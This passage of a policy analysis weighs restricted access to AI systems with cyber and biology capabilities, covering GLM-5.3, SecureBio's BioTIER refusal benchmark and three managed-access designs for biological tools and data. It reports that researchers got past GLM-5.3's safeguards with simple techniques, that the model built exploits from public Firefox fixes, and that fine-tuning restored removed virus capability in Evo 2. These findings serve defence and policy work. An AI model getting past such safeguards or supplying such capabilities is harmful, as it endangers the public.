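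Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conceded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the period of exclusivity was over, writing that models comparable to Mythos Preview had "now arrived". They got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in showing that its rival is careless. Lee and Barry's estimate also suggests that GLM-5.3 was not quite as strong as Mythos Preview, since counting back six or seven months from its August release gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

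The usual reply is that even a temporary delay is worth having. Just Security explained that Anthropic and OpenAI designed their restricted programmes to give defenders a head start before attackers got models of this strength. For Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, that head start lasted about 20 weeks. A public release in April would have let attackers look for the same flaws at the same time as Anthropic's partners. Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that it also saw some value in a head start, though it chose a much shorter one.

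A software flaw remains dangerous until the repair reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied repairs that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the repairs and built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Defenders who use a restricted model to publish hundreds of repairs therefore also give attackers clues. The head start from restricted access helps only users whose software updates before attackers can work out the flaws, so a hospital with old equipment may get little benefit.

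Z.ai drew a different conclusion from the spread of these tools. Baptista and Chen reported its argument that small security teams and open-source developers should have them too, instead of a few closed companies deciding who does. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, in support of openness. It also quotes a critic who says attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points are true of some users. Hugging Face had the staff and machines to run GLM-5.2 during an attack, but most hospitals wouldn't.

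The evidence supports blocking a new hacking capability for some months, if defenders get access quickly. Saxe's complaint was largely that they could not get access, which is as much a reason to vet them faster as to stop vetting. The evidence gives much less support to keeping a block after open models have caught up, because an attacker can then use an open model, at an estimated $46 for one of AISI's long simulated attacks. The US government has to review its list of select agents every two years, and a developer could review each block whenever an open model matches the blocked capability. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such a rule.

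### BioTIER: one answer for everybody

In biology, SecureBio has tested whether ordinary safeguards can do the sorting without any vetting. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a set of 542 questions by 15 experts with doctorates, who checked them in three rounds. They fall into three classes:

- 249 on the most dangerous information, which a model should refuse to give anyone
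- 149 on research that could help or harm, which a model should refuse to discuss with the public but allow for verified researchers
- 144 on harmless biology, some of it close to the dangerous topics, which a model should always answer

SecureBio tested the questions on 52 models from 10 developers, released between 2022 and 2026. It combined the first two classes into one refusal score. Models refused anywhere from under 10% to almost all of the questions in those classes. The best-scoring open-weight model refused less than half. Many models answered all the harmless questions, and the worst answered 75%. Models that refused a larger share of the dangerous questions also tended to refuse more harmless ones, mostly those nearest the boundary.

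SecureBio concluded that strict closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open models are available, and it estimated the gap between them at about four months. This is the availability objection, which is somewhat weaker in biology because a user who gets an answer must still do the laboratory work.

The test also shows why a good refusal score is not enough. A model that treats everyone the same must either refuse to answer the 149 middle questions for a vaccine researcher or answer them for a stranger. If every question counts equally, a model that refuses all of the most dangerous questions and answers the middle ones scores 249 out of 398, or 63%. A model that refuses all 398 scores 100%, but it is useless to the verified researchers whom SecureBio wants it to help. As with security requests, the model needs information from outside the conversation, such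 as a marker on the researcher's account, to tell researchers from strangers.

BioTIER could test such an exemption directly if someone ran the same questions through an approved account. The model should then answer the middle class of questions and still refuse the first. The published results do not include this test, which would need repeating because safeguards change quickly. During the three months when SecureBio was finishing its paper, the refusal score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30%, while the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 fell.

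### Three designs for biology

Three proposals from early 2026 would give verified researchers access that the public lacks. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) borrows from the rules that make banks check their customers. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, covers specialised tools trained on biological data, such as programs that design proteins. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) would control the data used to train such tools.

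| | Who vouches for the user | What the operator monitors | Who bears the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know Your Scientist | The researcher's institution | Designs that resemble known pathogens; changes in behaviour over time | The user, and an institution that keeps vouching for bad users |
| NTI managed access | Nobody at low risk; at the highest level, a colleague may confirm the project | Number, pattern and content of requests, if the tool stays on a server | Mainly the user, through refused requests and licence terms |
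| Biosecurity Data Levels | The institution, through a data access agreement | Logins, downloads, unusual behaviour and results leaving a secure system | Not specified; agreements bind the researcher and institution |

Nobody has yet tested any of the three designs on a real population of applicants, so the older licensing regimes are the best evidence of how the designs might fail.

### Know Your Scientist

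Feldman and colleagues note that software can compare a designed protein with known pathogens but will miss a dangerous design that resembles nothing in nature. They add that nobody can reliably predict from a sequence whether a protein will cause harm. They therefore want the host (whoever runs the tool) to rely less on judging each design and more on knowing who made it.

In the first tier, the researcher applies through a university, company or government laboratory, which confirms the person's identity and purpose and checks government sanctions lists. The host decides which institutions to trust and can demand more of them for riskier tools. An independent scientist can find an institution to act as sponsor and take on the responsibility.

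In the second tier, software screens each design as the tool produces it, and the host can freeze a suspicious result and ask about it. If a flu-vaccine researcher generates something that looks like a viral protein, a reviewer compares it with the declared project and lets the work continue. The reviewer would look more closely at the same result from someone who said they were studying mitochondria, the parts of cells that produce energy. The third tier combines these signals over time, and a person must review them before the host suspends anyone.

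This comparison with a declared purpose is the proposal's best feature. It would catch the kind of drift that went unnoticed under the Canadian exemption, when officials had no record of exporters' stated plans. A false letterhead like Harris's would also fail, because the host accepts applications only from institutions it already trusts.

An approved insider is harder to stop, and the three researchers admit that nobody has solved this problem. They cite the select-agent programme as a precedent for relying on institutions, but the FBI also checks each person in that programme. They reserve government vetting of individuals for a possible later stage covering the riskiest models. Under their basic proposal, a scientist like Bruce Ivins, whose employer had trusted him for two decades, would get access if that employer vouched for him.

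The penalties may also discourage institutions from reporting misuse. A user who breaks the rules loses access, and hosts share a list of excluded people and institutions so that nobody on it can move to another tool. An institution that repeatedly vouches for such users can lose access for all its researchers. Suppose a university has 200 approved researchers and discovers that one has misused a tool. If it has already had one such case, reporting this one puts the other 199 researchers' access at risk, so it has a reason to deal with the matter quietly. Hosts could weaken that reason by penalizing institutions less when they report themselves, as the State Department may do with exporters.

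A shared exclusion list also makes mistakes more harmful, and successful appeals against select-agent refusals show that mistakes happen. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals and review times to each host. A scientist whom one company lists by mistake could lose access to every participating tool without any host having to hear an appeal. Hosts may also consider existing relationships when deciding which institutions to trust, which gives current customers an advantage over newcomers.

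The design needs no new law, so a company could adopt it now through its terms of service. It fails if anyone publishes a comparable tool openly, so its designers say such tools must not be open source.

### Managed access for biological tools

Carter and Butchello interviewed developers and funders who had tried or considered restricting a tool or dataset, then took comments from other experts. They sort tools into four levels of risk and treat downloading a tool differently from using it on someone else's server.

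| Risk | Example | Who may download the whole model | Who may use it on a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or DNA from many species, without laboratory validation | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a common gene-therapy virus that escape immunity | Identified, legitimate users with a reason | Identified, legitimate users |
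| 4, high | Learned from dangerous pathogens and new laboratory data on their variants | Identified, legitimate users with a specific project | Identified, legitimate users with a reason |

The second level may require only an institutional email address. At the third, a reviewer looks at an identity document or calls the applicant, and confirms a connection to science through publications or an employer. At the fourth, the reviewer also checks the grant or the project's approval and may phone a colleague who knows about the plans.

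The terms for server use are easier because the operator keeps control of the model. Someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and copy it, and the developer can never get it back. On a server, the operator can notice an unusual number of requests or block a request that involves a dangerous pathogen. Server use also helps scientists who lack the computers or skills to run the model themselves, so this form of tighter control can give more people access.

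The table still lets a verified user download a tool at the highest risk level. The licence would forbid sharing it, but J. Reece Roth took his data to China despite having signed a contract that restricted it. Carter and Butchello suggest a technical safeguard, in which approved users work with the full model on protected computers that prevent it from being copied elsewhere. That safeguard looks necessary for the fourth level.

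Developers also judge the risk of their own tools, often without help from a security expert. The same weakness let Dugway certify its own anthrax as dead. The two writers recommend working with biosecurity experts but don't require an outsider to confirm the risk level. A developer who wants publications and users has a reason to rate the risk low, and many journals and funders add to this pressure by requiring open release.

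Their interviewees foresaw many of the complaints about cost and exclusion that scientists make about the older regimes. Small laboratories lack the staff to check users, and the usual signs of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions over new ones and those in poorer countries. One interviewee wanted a person to decide who gets access, so that unusual applicants could explain their circumstances. Some foreign scientists might not trust a platform run by the US government, and some American scientists feared that giving their names could make them targets for funding cuts.

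A shared platform that does the checking for many developers would address several of these problems, though it would be expensive. CEPI, the vaccine funder, is building managed access into its pandemic preparedness system, along with other protections that may include an AI agent to watch for risks. Jaime Yassif wrote for NTI that the organisation would next define its risk levels more precisely and work with partners on a demonstration platform.

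### Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues would act earlier, by controlling the data used to train models, because biological models seem to learn dangerous skills mainly from particular data. When the developers of two such models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out data on certain viruses, the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Some of the same researchers then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, and it regained some of that ability. Someone with the right data can therefore undo the protection in an open model, but would have to do expensive laboratory work first if they lacked that data. Data controls thus answer the availability objection better than a block on one company's chatbot does.

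One proposal sorts biological data into five levels. Level 0 covers nearly all biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers general information on the genes and proteins of viruses that infect people, animals or plants. Level 2 covers traits such as the ability to jump between species, and Level 3 covers how human viruses spread, cause disease and resist treatment. Level 4 covers data on variants that are more dangerous than natural ones. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* reports an estimate that only about 1% of data would face extra restrictions.

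The controls tighten with each level. Level 1 users register, and the provider logs their activity and limits how much they can take. Level 2 adds stronger proof of identity. From Level 3, a researcher needs approval for the particular use and works in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system of the kind already used for some health records. The researcher's program runs inside that system, and a checker reviews the results before they leave. The raw data stays there, so the researcher can't carry it abroad on a laptop. Such systems have worked for health statistics, but training a large AI model inside one would need far more computing power.

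The proposal is explicitly designed to avoid faults in earlier research rules. It calls for objective definitions, on the grounds that vague ones leave local committees to guess. It also calls for decisions within a guaranteed time and appeals to an independent body. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, so that an agency that funds the research doesn't also police it. This would avoid the position that the National Institute on Drug Abuse held over research marijuana. The rules would cover private companies as well as scientists with government grants.

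The lead scientist would classify the data before collecting any, and a local or regional committee would review the decision. Exporters under the Canadian exemption made similar judgements without such review. Because a committee at the scientist's own university may still be lenient towards a colleague, the Board itself would review the most worrying experiments.

Levels could also become outdated. The designers admit that some models already predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences, without the laboratory measurements that their higher levels protect. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a related article in *Science*, recommends that governments regularly reassess such restrictions. Tier 1 of the select-agent list has only grown, which suggests that a duty to reassess may not be enough unless the rules also specify what would justify lifting a restriction.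 Bloomfield and colleagues name one such case, a serious ongoing outbreak, when researchers need to share data on the pathogen quickly.

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. The statement they signed supports data controls in general, so it is weaker support for these particular levels. The controls would apply only to new data. Yassif thinks trying to remove data that is already public would probably be futile and could harm public health work that depends on it.

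The plan's greatest difficulty is that Congress, and eventually every country with major biology laboratories, would have to act. Even a law may not bring quick change, as the DEA's delay in carrying out the 2025 drug law showed. As a stopgap, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, write the first version of the rules. These would bind only the scientists it funds, so a private company could keep collecting and publishing the same data.
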